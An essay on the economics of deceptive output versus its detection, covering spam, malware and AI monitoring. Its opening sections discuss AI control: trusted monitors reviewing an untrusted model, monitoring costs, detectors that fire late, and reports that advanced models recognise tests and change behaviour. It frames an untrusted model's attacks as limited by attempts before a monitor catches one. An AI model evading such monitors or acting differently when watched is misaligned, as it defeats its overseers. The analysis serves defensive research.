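# The cost of producing deceptive output and the cost of monitoring it

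## What is being compared: the cost of producing and of checking one item

Spam, malware, payment fraud and faked images all cost something to produce and to detect. A spammer pays only for the spam, but the mail provider has to filter every message, including harmless ones, because it doesn't know which are spam until it checks them. Whether checking is cheaper than deceiving therefore depends on the number of harmless items per fake and the cost of the check's mistakes, as well as the prices of one fake and one check.

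An *item* is the unit a check examines: one message, file, payment, image, report or conversation, or one task by an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step work with software tools). The *base rate* is the share of all items that are deceptive or harmful.

### Why the price of checking matters in AI safety

Most of the experience with this problem comes from computer security and banking, but AI developers now have a version of it inside their own systems. A capable model can write code and run commands on a company's machines, and tests before release do not fully establish how it will behave afterwards. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of a study based on 25 expert interviews, notes that the most advanced models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour in response.

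*AI control* is the name for safety measures meant to hold even if the model in use is trying to defeat them. A model is an *untrusted model* if its developer cannot rule out that it is hostile. The usual proposal is to have a second model, the *trusted monitor*, review what the untrusted model does and pass anything suspicious to a person. The developer must be confident that the monitor will not deceive it, so the monitor is usually a weaker model, since a model with little ability to plan a deception is easier to vouch for. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities, lists this mix of humans and weaker trusted systems among the open research problems and warns that monitors are imperfect and vulnerable to attack. A control protocol can also block a suspicious action, undo it, or have the model produce the output again, as UK AISI notes.

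Monitoring uses computation on every task, honest or not. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) estimates that checking every interaction with a second model of similar ability could double the cost of the service. The paper is about malicious users, but the estimate also applies to hostile models. OpenAI monitors all the tool-using work that its model GPT-6 Astra does for outside customers, and reports that this comes "with significant compute cost". A developer facing a doubled bill has a reason to check only a sample, which leaves some of the work unchecked. A weaker monitor is cheaper to run, but it may miss more and raise more false alarms, and those errors have costs too.

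### The defender's cost and the attacker's

Write *D* for the defender's average cost per item, taken over all items:

**D = s + e·r + m·L + f·F**

The *screening cost*, s, is the cost of running an automatic check on one item. The check sends a share e of all items to a more expensive reviewer, such as a stronger model or a person. This is called *escalation*, and each such review costs r. Undetected harmful items make up a share m of all items, and each causes a loss L. The defender also wrongly blocks a share f of all items, at a cost F each, for example by refusing a customer's payment in a shop or throwing away an agent's honest work.

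The first two terms are spending and the last two are damage. A defender who counts only spending will conclude that not checking at all is cheapest. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) counts both a detector's running cost and the damage from its misses as part of its cost. The quantity m is a share of all items, not of the harmful ones. If b is the base rate and R is the *recall*, the share of harmful items that the check catches, then m = b·(1 − R). Where harm is very rare, m stays tiny even for a poor detector, and the damage depends mostly on the size of L.

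L is less constant than the formula suggests, because a detection can come too late. In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) assembled 9,429 runs by coding agents and marked the step at which the harm began in each harmful run. A detector with 847 hand-written rules had a recall of 86%. However, over three-quarters of its alerts fired on harmless steps before anything had gone wrong, and only 23% of its detections fell within the three steps after the harm began, about what random timing would give. The detector looks good by the usual measures, but in the formula much of its apparent recall belongs under false alarms or under m·L.

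The sender's side of the comparison is the *attack cost*, A, which is the cost of producing and delivering one deceptive item. Dividing A by the share of deceptive items that get through gives the cost per success. If an item costs a tenth of a cent and one in a thousand gets through, each success costs a dollar. A filter therefore raises the sender's cost per success, even though the sender doesn't pay for the filter. If it cuts the share that gets through from 10% to 1%, each success costs ten times as much.

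Now take some invented prices, with one item in a thousand deceptive, a recall of 90%, and an attack cost of 5 cents.

| Term | Assumption | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|
| s | automatic check on every item | $0.001 |
| e·r | 1 item in 100 reviewed, at $4 | $0.040 |
| m·L | 1 item in 10,000 harmful and missed, at $200 | $0.020 |
| f·F | 1 item in 1,000 wrongly blocked, at $10 | $0.010 |
| D | sum of the four | $0.071 |

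The screening cost, s, is a fiftieth of the attacker's 5 cents per item, but the defender's total cost per item, D, is 7.1 cents, so defence is cheaper only if we count screening alone. Comparing one item with one item also understates the defender's costs, because the defender must check 999 harmless items for each deceptive one. For every 5 cents the attacker spends, the defender therefore bears a total cost of $71, including $1 for screening.

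The defence is still worthwhile in this example. Without any check, the defender would lose $200 on one item in a thousand, or 20 cents per item, compared with 7.1 cents with the check. *Make the Adversary Spend More* (Cantelli-Forti, Marasco and colleagues, 2026), a paper on decoy computer systems, treats the defender's and attacker's decisions separately. A defence makes sense as long as it costs less than the loss it prevents. An attack makes sense as long as its expected gain exceeds its cost, and the attacker's gain need not equal the victim's loss. With the figures above, the attacker pays 50 cents per success and will carry on if a success brings in more than that, so both sides can be right to continue indefinitely.

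The ratio between the two costs matters when the volume of attempts grows. Each additional deceptive item costs the attacker 5 cents. It costs the defender $23.60 on average, because nine times out of ten it leads to a $4 review and the tenth time to a $200 loss. An attacker who can cheaply make many more attempts can therefore overwhelm the defender's reviewers long before the cost of screening becomes noticeable.

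### Ten harmful items in a million

When harmful items are rare, even a check with a low false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than correct flags. Suppose a check is run on a million items, ten of which are harmful. Its recall is 80%, so it catches eight. Its *false positive rate*, the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags, is 0.1%, so it also flags about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless items. A reviewer then has to open about 1,008 items to find the eight harmful ones. The *precision*, the share of flagged items that are harmful, is about 0.8%.

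Better recall hardly helps. A check that caught all ten would have a precision of 1%. Lowering the false positive rate to one in 100,000, on the other hand, leaves ten false alarms beside the eight true ones, and precision jumps to 44%. (What the thousand reviews come to in money, for AI agents, is a matter for a later section.)

The argument comes from Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small computer network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which touches about ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events. At a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, the security officer gets about a hundred false alarms a day and at most two real ones, so about 2% of alarms are real. Axelsson thought nobody would bother to check the alarms at that point. He estimated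 that a useful detector would need a false alarm rate of around one in 100,000, and doubted that anyone could reach it with decent recall. He also repeated a piece of lore that the best time to defeat a burglar alarm is during the working day, when false alarms have made the guards lax.

Progress since then has been slow, at least for detectors that look for unusual behaviour rather than match known attacks. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most of them still raised about one false alarm per 100 harmless events, with rare exceptions at one per 1,000. With this many false alarms, acting on every alarm is expensive, but ignoring the alarms makes the detector useless, as *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes.

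Published test results can hide this problem. In the main test set of Felicia and colleagues, 8.1% of the agent runs are harmful. At that base rate, the check from the example above would have a precision of almost 99%, with the same recall and false positive rate. The team defends 8.1% as conservative compared with the failure rates in other benchmarks. That is fair for careless or easily misled agents, but 8.1% is probably far too high for deliberate sabotage, and the team writes that genuine rogue events are too rare for statistical evaluation. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) warns that inflated base rates make precision misleading, and recommends comparing false positives with the real number of harmless items so that readers can see the workload.

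The choice of item also matters because a false positive rate means little unless the reader knows whether it is per step or per run. The runs in *StepShield* average 12.7 steps, so a check that wrongly flags one harmless step in a thousand will raise a false alarm in about 1.3% of harmless runs, if its errors are independent.

### Cascades

The standard way to reduce the reviewers' work is to add another automatic check before them. A *cascade* is a chain of checks in which each stage receives only the items flagged by the cheaper stage before it. Kramár and colleagues trace the idea in machine learning to a 2001 paper by Viola and Jones. Their own version begins with an *activation probe*, a very small classifier that is almost free to run because it reads internal signals the model already computes. The probe handles the clear positives and clear negatives, and a full language model judges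 only the cases in between. Together they made fewer errors than the language model alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost.

A cascade replaces the review cost r in the formula with the cost of the next stage. With two automatic stages and a person at the end, the cost per item is s₁ + e₁·(s₂ + e₂·r), where e₂ is the share of the second stage's items that go on to the person. Because e₁ is small, the second check can cost hundreds of times as much as the first without adding much to the total. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a longer chain for the company's internal use of its models: activation probes, a reviewing model, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation, and finally a human response.

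Adding a second check reduces the person's workload but lowers recall. If the second check keeps 90% of the true alarms among the 1,008 flagged items and dismisses 95% of the false ones, the person reviews about 57 items, of which about seven are harmful. Precision rises from 0.8% to nearly 13%, while recall falls from 80% to 72%. No later stage can recover the two harmful items that the first check missed, because, as *Exstill* (2026) observes of the cascades now in use at AI companies, the strong classifier receives only what the cheap one flags. The calculation also assumes that the second check does not repeat the first one's mistakes. If both wrongly flag the same harmless items, the person will have many more than 57 to review.

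### Costs paid once and costs paid every time

The formula so far covers only *marginal costs*, the costs that one more item adds. Defenders also have *fixed costs*, such as collecting examples, training a classifier and writing a detection rule, which don't depend on how many items arrive. A fixed cost K spread over N items adds K/N to the cost of each. A classifier that costs a million dollars to build adds a tenth of a cent per message for a provider that handles a billion messages, and a dollar per message for a firm that handles a million. This gives small organisations a strong reason to buy their checking from large ones.

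When a check costs very little per item, its fixed cost can be most of the total. The probes built by Kramár and colleagues cost almost nothing to run on each prompt, but training them directly on long inputs would have made training more than ten times as expensive, so the team redesigned them to avoid that expense.

Attackers also spread fixed costs, by writing a phishing kit or malware builder once and using or selling it many times. The comparison depends on how long each side's investment lasts. N is the number of items a classifier checks before attackers change their method and the defender has to build again, so attackers who change methods quickly and cheaply shorten the life of an expensive classifier. Human review gains nothing from scale, because the thousandth review takes about as long as the first.

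### Who can measure what

The evidence is better for the defender's costs than for the attacker's. A defender owns its machines and employs its reviewers, so it can log computation, storage, energy and working minutes about as precisely as it likes, but the attacker's costs have to be inferred. Cantelli-Forti and colleagues propose judging a decoy by the ratio of attacker effort to defender cost. They would estimate that effort from how long an intruder stays, how many commands they type, how often they return and how complex their uploaded files are. Somebody has to choose weights to convert these proxies into a cost, and so far the team has measured only the defender's half of the ratio. They advise claiming a favourable exchange only if the claim holds under unfavourable assumptions, and the same caution applies to most published figures for A.

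The defender's own records are also incomplete. They cover s and e·r, and complaints from people whose items the defender wrongly blocked give some idea of f·F. But they omit misses that nobody ever discovers, so to fill in m, the defender has to estimate the rate of attacks it does not know about. *A Survey on Security Metrics* also raises this difficulty.

The idea of an attack cost needs some adjustment for an untrusted AI model, because the model's developer pays for the computation whether the work is honest or sabotaged. In money, A is therefore close to zero, and dividing it by the share of attacks that get through yields nothing useful. Such a model is limited by the number of attempts it can make before a monitor catches one.

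## Email spam: the price of sending, filtering and reading a message

Email spam is bulk mail that its recipients did not ask for, most of it advertising or fraud. Its costs are better documented than those of most other kinds of deception, because researchers got inside the networks that sent spam, and economists with access to Yahoo's data worked out what blocking it cost. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) covers the costs of both sending and blocking. Its prices date from about 2008 to 2012, when Yahoo was one of the largest mail providers, and are now out of date.

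Most email in those years was harmful, unlike most items in the earlier examples. Spam had made up 80 to 90% of all email for several years, according to Conversable Economist's *Email Spam Declines?* (2013), a post by the editor of the journal that published Rao and Reiley. At that rate, a provider checks four to nine spam messages for every honest one, whereas the invented example in the previous section had 999 harmless items for each deceptive one. It is therefore fair here to compare the price of sending one message directly with the price of screening one.

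### What it cost to send a million messages

Most spam came from *botnets*, networks of ordinary people's computers that criminals control through malware. *The Underground Economy of Spam*, by Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues, draws on the contents of 16 servers belonging to a botnet called Cutwail and a copy of a private forum where spammers traded, both obtained in August 2010. Customers paid roughly $100 to $500 per million messages to have a campaign sent for them. Larger customers could rent a botnet able to send 100 million messages a day for $10,000 a month, or about $3.30 per million messages at full capacity.

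Rao and Reiley cite this rental offer as 10 million messages a day, which gives $33 per million. The tenfold difference looks like a slip, and their own totals suggest that the lower price is closer to the truth. They put the volume of spam at about 90 billion messages a day and the trade's gross revenue at about $200 million a year, so a million messages earned about $6. At $33 per million, sending all that spam would have cost over a billion dollars a year, five times what the whole trade took in. At $3.30 it would have cost about $110 million. (Botnet owners who sent their own spam paid no rent, so this is not proof.)

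Spammers also had to buy addresses and replace lost bots. A list of a million email addresses cost $25 to $50, more than sending one message to each of them, although a list can serve many campaigns. Addresses at free providers such as Gmail, Hotmail and Yahoo sold for nearly half the normal price. Stone-Gross and colleagues attribute this to those providers' better filters, so the discount is a rough market estimate of a good filter's value. Botnets sometimes shrank by half in a day, and replacing the lost machines cost $300 to $800 per 10,000 new infections.

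The Cutwail botnet's servers recorded 1.7 trillion delivery attempts, of which mail servers accepted 30%. Filtering explains only some of the failures, since 53% of the errors came from addresses that did not exist and 17% from blocklists of known spam sources.

### Twenty-eight sales

The price of sending spam is hard to interpret without knowing how many messages it takes to make a sale. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, measured that number by inserting themselves into a working botnet called Storm. Storm's master servers issued orders through proxy machines to worker machines, which sent the mail. The team ran eight of the proxies and rewrote the orders so that the links in the spam led to harmless copies of the advertised websites. The same people would have received the same amount of spam anyway. Visitors to the copied pharmacy site could fill a shopping cart,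 but the checkout button led to an error page. The team counted each attempt to check out as a sale.

Over 26 days the workers sent 347.6 million pharmacy messages. Mail servers accepted an estimated 82.7 million, 10,522 visits followed, and 28 visitors tried to buy something, for a total of $2,731.88. That is one attempted purchase per 12.4 million messages sent. Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012) gives one in three million, which counts only the messages that mail servers accepted and so makes spam look four times as productive as it was for the sender. Storm had a higher response rate in two campaigns that disguised its malware as free software for reading an electronic postcard. One computer ran the file for every 230,000 messages.

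The pharmacies paid about 40 to 50% of each sale to whoever brought in the customer, so the 28 sales earned the sender less than $1,400. Sending the messages would have cost more than $25,000 at the retail price Kanich and colleagues knew of, just under $80 per million. They calculated that retail delivery would have to be 20 times cheaper, or about $4 per million, for the spam to be profitable, and concluded that Storm's owners were probably sending it for themselves. Two years later, Cutwail's rental price was just below that $4 threshold.

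With a profit of $50 per sale, which Rao and Reiley assume, each sending price implies a different break-even rate.

| Sending price per million | Where the price comes from | Messages per sale at break-even |
|---|---|---|
| $3.30 | Cutwail rental, from Stone-Gross and colleagues | 15 million |
| $6 | "$30 for 5 million messages", from Rao and Reiley's working paper | 8.3 million |
| $33 | Cutwail rental, as Rao and Reiley cite it | 1.5 million |
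| $100–500 | Retail campaigns | 100,000–500,000 |

Rao and Reiley's working paper uses both the second and the third of these prices, and the published version did not resolve the discrepancy. Pearson's *The economics of spam*, a summary for students, repeats the published version's figures, in which 8.3 million messages reach 150,000 inboxes and produce 375 clicks and one sale. Those figures imply a price of $6 per million messages. The published conclusion, quoted in dotat.at's *All the Spammers in the World May Only Make $200 Million*, gives a price of $20 to $50 per million, which implies one sale per 1 to 2.5 million messages.

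At the best-supported price, $3.30, the break-even rate is one sale per 15 million messages. This is the only price in the table at which the Storm campaign would have covered its costs, with little to spare. The campaign made only 28 sales, so chance alone could shift its rate by a third in either direction, and Kanich and colleagues warn strongly against applying it to other campaigns. Still, all of these rates are far below the response rate of about 2% that paper junk mail needs to be profitable, a comparison that the campaign group Stop Junk Mail (2012) draws from Rao and Reiley.

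### What it cost to screen them

Rao and Reiley report that Yahoo spent about $55 million a year protecting about 500 million accounts, or 11 cents per account. The cost per message depends on how much spam each account received. If each received 100 spam messages a day, or 36,500 a year, screening cost about $3 per million messages. That is about a tenth of the cost of sending them if sending cost $33 per million. If sending cost $3.30 per million, the two costs were about equal, and these figures don't support the claim that screening spam was far cheaper than sending it.

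A hundred spam messages a day per account is also a generous assumption, because it implies that Yahoo received 50 billion a day, more than half of the world's supply. In Storm's three campaigns, about 6% of the targeted addresses were at Yahoo's main and Indian domains. If that share held for all spam, each account received about 11 messages a day, and screening cost $27 per million messages, or less than three thousandths of a cent each. Storm's address list was not a fair sample of the world's spam, so the true cost probably lies between $3 and $27 per million.

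### Five seconds at $25 an hour

Reading a spam message costs more than sending or filtering it. Rao and Reiley assume that a person needs five seconds to deal with each message and that an hour is worth $25, so each message costs the recipient 3.5 cents. This is about 1,000 times the cost of sending the message at $33 per million, and about 10,000 times at $3.30. A filter costing $27 per million therefore pays for itself if it stops one spam message in a thousand.

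The loss from a missed item (L in the cost formula) is only 3.5 cents for ordinary advertising spam, and misses are expensive only because there are so many. A false alarm can cost much more. If losing a genuine message costs its recipient $5 (an invented figure), then blocking one by mistake does as much harm as letting through 144 pieces of spam. Providers therefore move doubtful messages to a junk folder instead of deleting them, which leaves the final review to the user, who is unpaid and may not do it.

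### Reconstructing the 100:1 ratio

Rao and Reiley's best-known result is that spam costs society about $100 for every dollar it earns. Stop Junk Mail reconstructed the larger part of that cost, which is recipients' time. Of the 90 billion spam messages sent each day, 1.2% reach an inbox, or 394 billion a year. At five seconds per message, they take 547.5 million hours, worth $13.7 billion at $25 an hour. Rao and Reiley add $6.5 billion for anti-spam technology, based on work by Ferris Research. The total is $20.2 billion, compared with revenue of $200 million.

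The cost and revenue in the ratio may not cover the same people. The abstract gives the $20 billion as a cost to American firms and consumers, and the $200 million as worldwide revenue. But 90 billion messages is the world's daily total, so the calculation assumes that Americans receive all the world's spam, as Stop Junk Mail objects. Hern (2012), in *The economics of spam*, quotes a passage of the published text that gives the $20 billion as a worldwide cost. The populations would then match, but everyone's time would be valued at an American wage. The revenue figure also varies. Hern found revenue of about $300 million in the same paper, which would lower the ratio to 67:1, and the working paper, Reiley and Rao (2012), gives a loss of $100 per dollar of profit, not revenue.

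The five-second estimate matters more than any of this. The economist Joshua Gans, who had discussed the paper at a conference, asked around and found that people needed about one second. In *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (Digitopoly, 2012), he uses that figure to put the cost of users' time at $2.8 billion. The ratio then falls to about 46:1, or 31:1 with the higher revenue figure. Stop Junk Mail argues that such moments have no cost at all, since nobody would have spent the 22 seconds a day working. That reasoning is too broad, because it would mean that any nuisance has no cost as long as it comes in small pieces. Still, most of the $20 billion is not money that anybody could recover.

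With those corrections, the ratio measures how much harm a criminal trade does to bystanders for each dollar it takes in, and even 31:1 is high. By comparison, Hern reports that car theft costs society about $10 for every dollar the thieves make. The ratio does not compare the defender's spending with the attacker's, because only a third of the numerator is spending on defence, and the denominator is what spammers earned, which equals what they spent only if competition had reduced their profits to zero.

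Filtering could have been a good investment even if the ratio is high. Rao and Reiley estimate that without it users would have received 100 times as much spam, at a cost of over $1 trillion in lost time, though they add that people would have given up email long before that. Gans concludes that keeping a system in which anyone can write to a stranger cost $8 to $20 billion a year, and wonders if it was worth it.

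### Why filtering became cheap

Yahoo refused about 80% of its incoming mail unread because of the sending machine's internet address. Looking up an address in a list takes far less computation than analysing a text, and the sender cannot get round it by rewording the message. Cutwail's machines regularly checked whether they were on a blocklist. According to the spammers' own records, 46% were listed after three hours online and 90% after about 18 hours. In the Storm study, 81% of the worker machines that reported on their deliveries appeared on a single widely used list at some point, most of them before the researchers saw them receive any orders to send.

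Users helped providers catch the mail that got past the address check. When some users mark a message as spam, the provider can look for the same words and links in everyone else's mail, so a few people spending seconds on a report protect millions of others. Spammers responded with creative misspellings and large numbers of web addresses that all led to the same shop. They also cast "not spam" votes. Over four months of 2009, users who never reported any spam cast 63% of these votes at Yahoo, according to the paper as quoted by Conversable Economist. Cutwail's operators ran a copy of SpamAssassin, a free filter, on each server so that customers could adjust a message until it passed. This worked against anyone who used the public filter unchanged, but was less effective against a provider that kept its rules secret.

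Most of these costs are fixed, so they favour large providers. The team studying the Storm botnet added test accounts to the botnet's address lists and counted the messages that reached the inbox. Of every million pharmacy messages, 68 reached the inbox at Gmail, 17 at Yahoo and none at Hotmail. A commercial filtering appliance in the team's university department, set slightly permissively, let through 1,310 per million. One campaign is weak evidence for ranking the three providers, but the gap between them and the appliance is wide. Many smaller mail domains seemed to have no effective protection.

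The $6.5 billion spent on protective technology, itself a loose estimate, comes to about $200 per million spam messages sent at the time, at least seven times what Yahoo paid. Users moved to the providers with the best filters, which gave those providers more reports to learn from, and Reiley and Rao count economies of scale in spam prevention among the causes of concentration in the email market. Gans notes that firms have little to gain from a permanent end to spam if they sell protection or owe their market share to good filters.

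### Making the sender pay

Since a spammer earns only a few dollars per million messages, even a tiny charge per message should make spam unprofitable. In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1992), Dwork and Naor proposed to require computation instead of money. The sender's computer must solve a moderately hard puzzle tied to the message, and the recipient's computer can check the answer almost at once. Someone who writes twenty messages a day would not notice the delay, but sending a hundred million would require a great many computers.

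Spammers can use large numbers of hijacked computers to solve the puzzles. Laurie and Clayton raised this objection in 2004, in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*. They estimated how hard the puzzle would have to be to make spam unprofitable, and how hard it would have to be given the number of machines that spammers could hijack, and got similar answers. Using sending records from a large internet provider, they then found that puzzles this hard would have prevented a significant number of legitimate senders from sending as much email as before.

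If each message required solving a ten-second puzzle, one machine could send at most 8,640 messages a day. According to the Cutwail records, about 121,000 machines were online on an average day, so the botnet could still have sent a billion messages daily, a third of what mail servers were accepting from it in August 2010. A legitimate newsletter with a million subscribers would need 116 days of computing on one machine to send a single issue.

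Charging real money has the same problem. In one version, the sender posts a small bond, which the recipient may keep. Rao and Reiley point out that email has no way to attach payments, and that criminals would take over other people's accounts and use them to send paid messages to accounts of their own. A fee can also give the company that collects it a reason to let spam continue. *The economics of spam*, a set of lecture notes from MIT CSAIL, describes Chinese mobile carriers in this position, which earned a fee on every spam text message.

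CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that visitors to a website must type to prove they are human, made opening an account more expensive for spammers. Spammers wanted accounts because spam from a new account at a well-known provider gets past a blocklist of infected machines. They first wrote software to read the letters, then set up pornography sites whose visitors unknowingly solved CAPTCHAs in return for a free picture, and finally hired workers in low-wage countries. The advertised wage fell from nearly $10 per thousand CAPTCHAs in 2007 to $1 in 2009.

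CAPTCHAs cost spammers a tenth of a cent per account, so the cost per message depended on how many messages an account sent before the provider closed it. Closing an account after 100 messages added $10 per million messages, three times Cutwail's rental price, while closing it after 10,000 added 10 cents. In 2011 Yahoo received 2.5 million sign-ups a day and closed a quarter of the accounts immediately and another quarter within a week. Ten seconds spent solving a CAPTCHA cost an honest user 7 cents at Rao and Reiley's wage, 70 times what a spammer paid a worker to solve it.

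Spammers found it harder to arrange a cheap way to collect payment from customers. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) traced spam through every business it depended on, from web hosting to banking, using three months of data and more than 100 purchases from the advertised shops. A handful of banks handled the payments for 95% of the medicines, replica goods and software that spam advertised. One bank in Azerbaijan processed over 60% of the team's purchases, according to the project page at ICIR. A spammer can replace an infected computer for a few cents, but a shop that loses its bank has to persuade another one to take it on. Honest senders lose nothing when a bank drops such a shop.

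The pressure had some early effect. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) reports that the Norwegian parent of a Latvian bank named in the study said it had stopped working with the customer concerned. Virus Bulletin also doubts that cutting spammers off from the banks would end spam, partly because much of it doesn't sell goods. Data from Cutwail's servers support this point. The most common type of campaign on them was phishing, which tries to trick people into giving up passwords and doesn't depend on card payments. Rao and Reiley still favour action against the banks, and also suggest flooding the shops with fake orders. Gans had suggested a similar idea to Yahoo and Google some years earlier, and was told it would count as an attack under American law.

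Seizing a botnet's control servers is another way to raise the cost of sending spam. When Microsoft and its partners took over Rustock's servers in March 2011, worldwide spam fell by a third. Another botnet, Cutwail, survived several takedown attempts. Such operations take months of legal and technical work, and they don't stop anyone from building a new botnet.

### Spam written by AI

Spam has since shrunk as a share of email. Kaspersky, a security company, classed just under half of all email as spam in 2024. Google said in 2023 that Gmail stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware and blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. That percentage can include only spam that somebody eventually recognised. If the figure is accurate, about 15 million unwanted messages still reach inboxes each day. At 3.5 cents each, they would cost users about $190 million a year.

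Google also has rules for bulk senders that burden mainly spammers. Since February 2024, anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses has had to prove which domain the mail comes from and keep users' spam complaints below 0.3%. The publisher of an honest newsletter does this work once, when setting up its mail system, while a spammer has to start again with a new domain every time complaints mount up.

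Researchers at Columbia University and the security company Barracuda estimated in 2025 that AI wrote 51% of spam in April of that year. They trained a detector, assuming that people wrote nearly all spam sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They then applied it to mail that Barracuda's products had caught, so the estimate excludes spam that those products missed. The estimated share was only 14% for messages in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier.

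Using a language model saves little on bulk spam, because writing was never a large part of its cost. If a person spends an hour on a template, at $25, and a botnet sends 100 million copies, the writing adds 25 cents per million. The sender does gain better grammar and a supply of variants to try against the filters. Writing a new message for every recipient would cost far more. If a model costs 20 cents per million words, 150-word messages cost $30 per million to write, nine times what Cutwail charged for sending. A campaign that earns $6 per million would lose money this way, but the method can be profitable in targeted phishing, where one success may be worth thousands of dollars.

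A provider that had a similar model read all its mail would pay a similar amount, at or above the top of the range for Yahoo's entire screening cost. But it could have the model read only the 1% of messages that cheaper checks leave in doubt, which would add about 30 cents per million messages. A blocklist of sending machines also works equally well whether a message is fluent or misspelt.

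## Malware: the price of a new variant and of detecting it

Before a botnet can send spam, somebody has to infect its machines with *malware*, software that works against the owner of the computer it runs on. Antivirus programs check files for malware much as mail filters check messages for spam. But a malicious file only has to run, not persuade a reader as spam does, so its maker can change almost everything about how the file looks without making it less effective.

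### Fingerprints

The cheapest way to check a file is to compare it with a list of known malware. The antivirus program computes a *hash*, a short number derived from the file's contents that identifies it, and looks for that number in the list. The lookup takes a tiny fraction of a second, so it costs almost nothing, and it almost never flags a harmless file.

Any change to a file changes its fingerprint. Software can make such changes automatically without changing what the program does, so producing a new variant takes a moment of computing time. The check then misses every copy of the variant until somebody finds one and adds its fingerprint to the list.

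Caballero, Grier and colleagues, in *Measuring Pay-per-Install* (2011), measured how often attackers replace their malware with altered versions. They studied services that install customers' malware on other people's computers for a fee. The team imitated the software that these services run on infected machines and collected over a million downloads in six months, containing 9,153 different files. In August 2010, customers replaced a program with an altered version every 11 days on average. One fake antivirus product changed about every nine hours. A service called Zlob seemed to produce variants on request. The team asked it for the same program 27 times in a row and received 27 different files. If every victim gets a unique file, a fingerprint of the file on one machine won't detect the malware on another.

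Kaspersky's *The number of the year* (2025) reports an average of 500,000 malicious files a day in 2025, 7% more than in 2024. AV-TEST's *Malware*, a statistics page from a German testing institute, gives more than 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs a day. In 2018, AV-TEST counted 376,639. Because variants cost almost nothing to make, these numbers mostly reflect how often attackers find it useful to change a file. The number of genuinely new programs is far smaller.

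People could not examine that many files by hand. If an analyst took two hours per file and cost $75 an hour (both invented figures), examining Kaspersky's 500,000 files would take 125,000 analysts and cost $75 million a day.

### Cohen's proof

Spending more money also cannot produce a perfect detector. Fred Cohen, who ran some of the first experiments with computer viruses, proved in *Computer Viruses: Theory and Experiments* (1984) that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it is a virus, which he defined as a program that copies itself into other programs.

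The proof assumes that a perfect detector exists and derives a contradiction. Someone could write a program that runs the detector on itself and spreads only if the result is "not a virus". If the detector flags the program as a virus, the program doesn't spread, so it isn't one. If the detector doesn't flag it, the program spreads, so it is a virus. The result is wrong in both cases, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

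Cohen's result rules out a detector that classifies every possible program correctly, but it doesn't limit how rare errors can be among the programs people encounter. A detector that failed only on Cohen's self-referential example would be excellent. Defenders can also avoid one kind of error, missed viruses or false alarms, by accepting more of the other. A phone that runs only programs from an approved list stops every virus that isn't on the list, but it blocks harmless programs that nobody has submitted for approval.

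The proof implies that every detector gets some program wrong. The practical effect depends on how much it costs an attacker to find such a program and how soon the defender corrects the mistake.

### Watching what a program does

A defender can use *behavioural detection*, recording what a program does when it runs, such as which files it opens, which other programs it starts and which computers it contacts. Changing how the file looks does not help the attacker avoid this, because the altered program still does the same things.

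Caballero and colleagues ran their downloads in an isolated laboratory and sorted them by the network traffic they produced. The 313,791 downloads from August 2010 fell into 57 groups, and the team wrote a signature for each. These signatures matched 92% of the August downloads, and the rest appeared to be corrupted files that didn't run. Without updates, the same signatures matched 86% of downloads in September and 77% in October. A fingerprint, by comparison, lasted 11 days on average before the attacker changed the file. When each different file was counted only once, however often the services distributed it, the signatures matched only 36%. The team doubts that this figure means much, since a single unrecognised program can account for many different files if its owner alters it often.

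The sorting took a lot of manual work, but the team only had to understand 57 kinds of behaviour instead of 313,791 downloads. Antivirus companies can then spread the cost of that work over all their customers. Microsoft's Defender runs on more than a billion devices a month. If an analyst spends a 40-hour week on one malware family at $75 an hour, the work costs $3,000, or about three ten-thousandths of a cent per device. Free scanning websites help spread the cost further, because they often pass the files they receive to antivirus companies. When malware is made for a single victim, the whole $3,000 goes on protecting one organisation.

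Behavioural detection has drawbacks that fingerprint matching does not. The monitor has to watch harmless programs all the time, and it can't detect malware until the malware starts running, so some of the damage may already be done. It also raises more false alarms, because harmless programs do unusual things too.

### One change or eight

Luo (2026), in *Whetstones*, argues that behavioural detection can make evasion laborious. A fixed rule matches one specific thing, so an attacker can escape it by changing that thing, which takes a constant amount of work, or O(1) in computer science notation. A detector can instead learn a *baseline*, a statistical picture of what is normal on a machine, and flag whatever departs from it. An attacker then has to match normal behaviour on every feature the detector measures. With *d* independent features, the work grows in proportion to *d*, or O(*d*).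 Luo's detector describes each event by eight features.

If hiding on one feature costs very little, hiding on eight still costs little, so the number of features alone is not enough to support the argument. Luo adds that hiding on one feature tends to make a program stand out on another. For example, a disguised program name may look odd next to the name of the program that started it. Only a program that does nothing can hide on all the features at once.

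Luo also argues that defenders can learn faster than attackers, because they can train on millions of stored records while an attacker has to try each variant on a live system and risk discovery. Luo estimates the defender's advantage at a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. That advantage would shrink if the attacker could practise on a copy of the detector, and Luo has published the code. The attacker would still not know the baseline of each victim's machine, which the detector learns on the machine itself.

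To test these ideas, Luo built both an adaptive malware program and a detector, and ran them against each other on isolated machines. Four existing security products failed to notice the malware as it completed its tasks, although one ran without its online service and another with only 25 rules. Luo's detector had a recall of 93% against the same malware. It also needs very little computing power. Its core model has fewer than a million parameters, trains in about three minutes on a graphics processor and can work in real time on an ordinary processor.

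False alarms are a bigger problem. The paper reports a false positive rate of 3.84% alongside the 93% recall in its main result. But in the test where Luo switched off parts of the detector to see what each contributed, the complete detector had a false positive rate of 24.7%.

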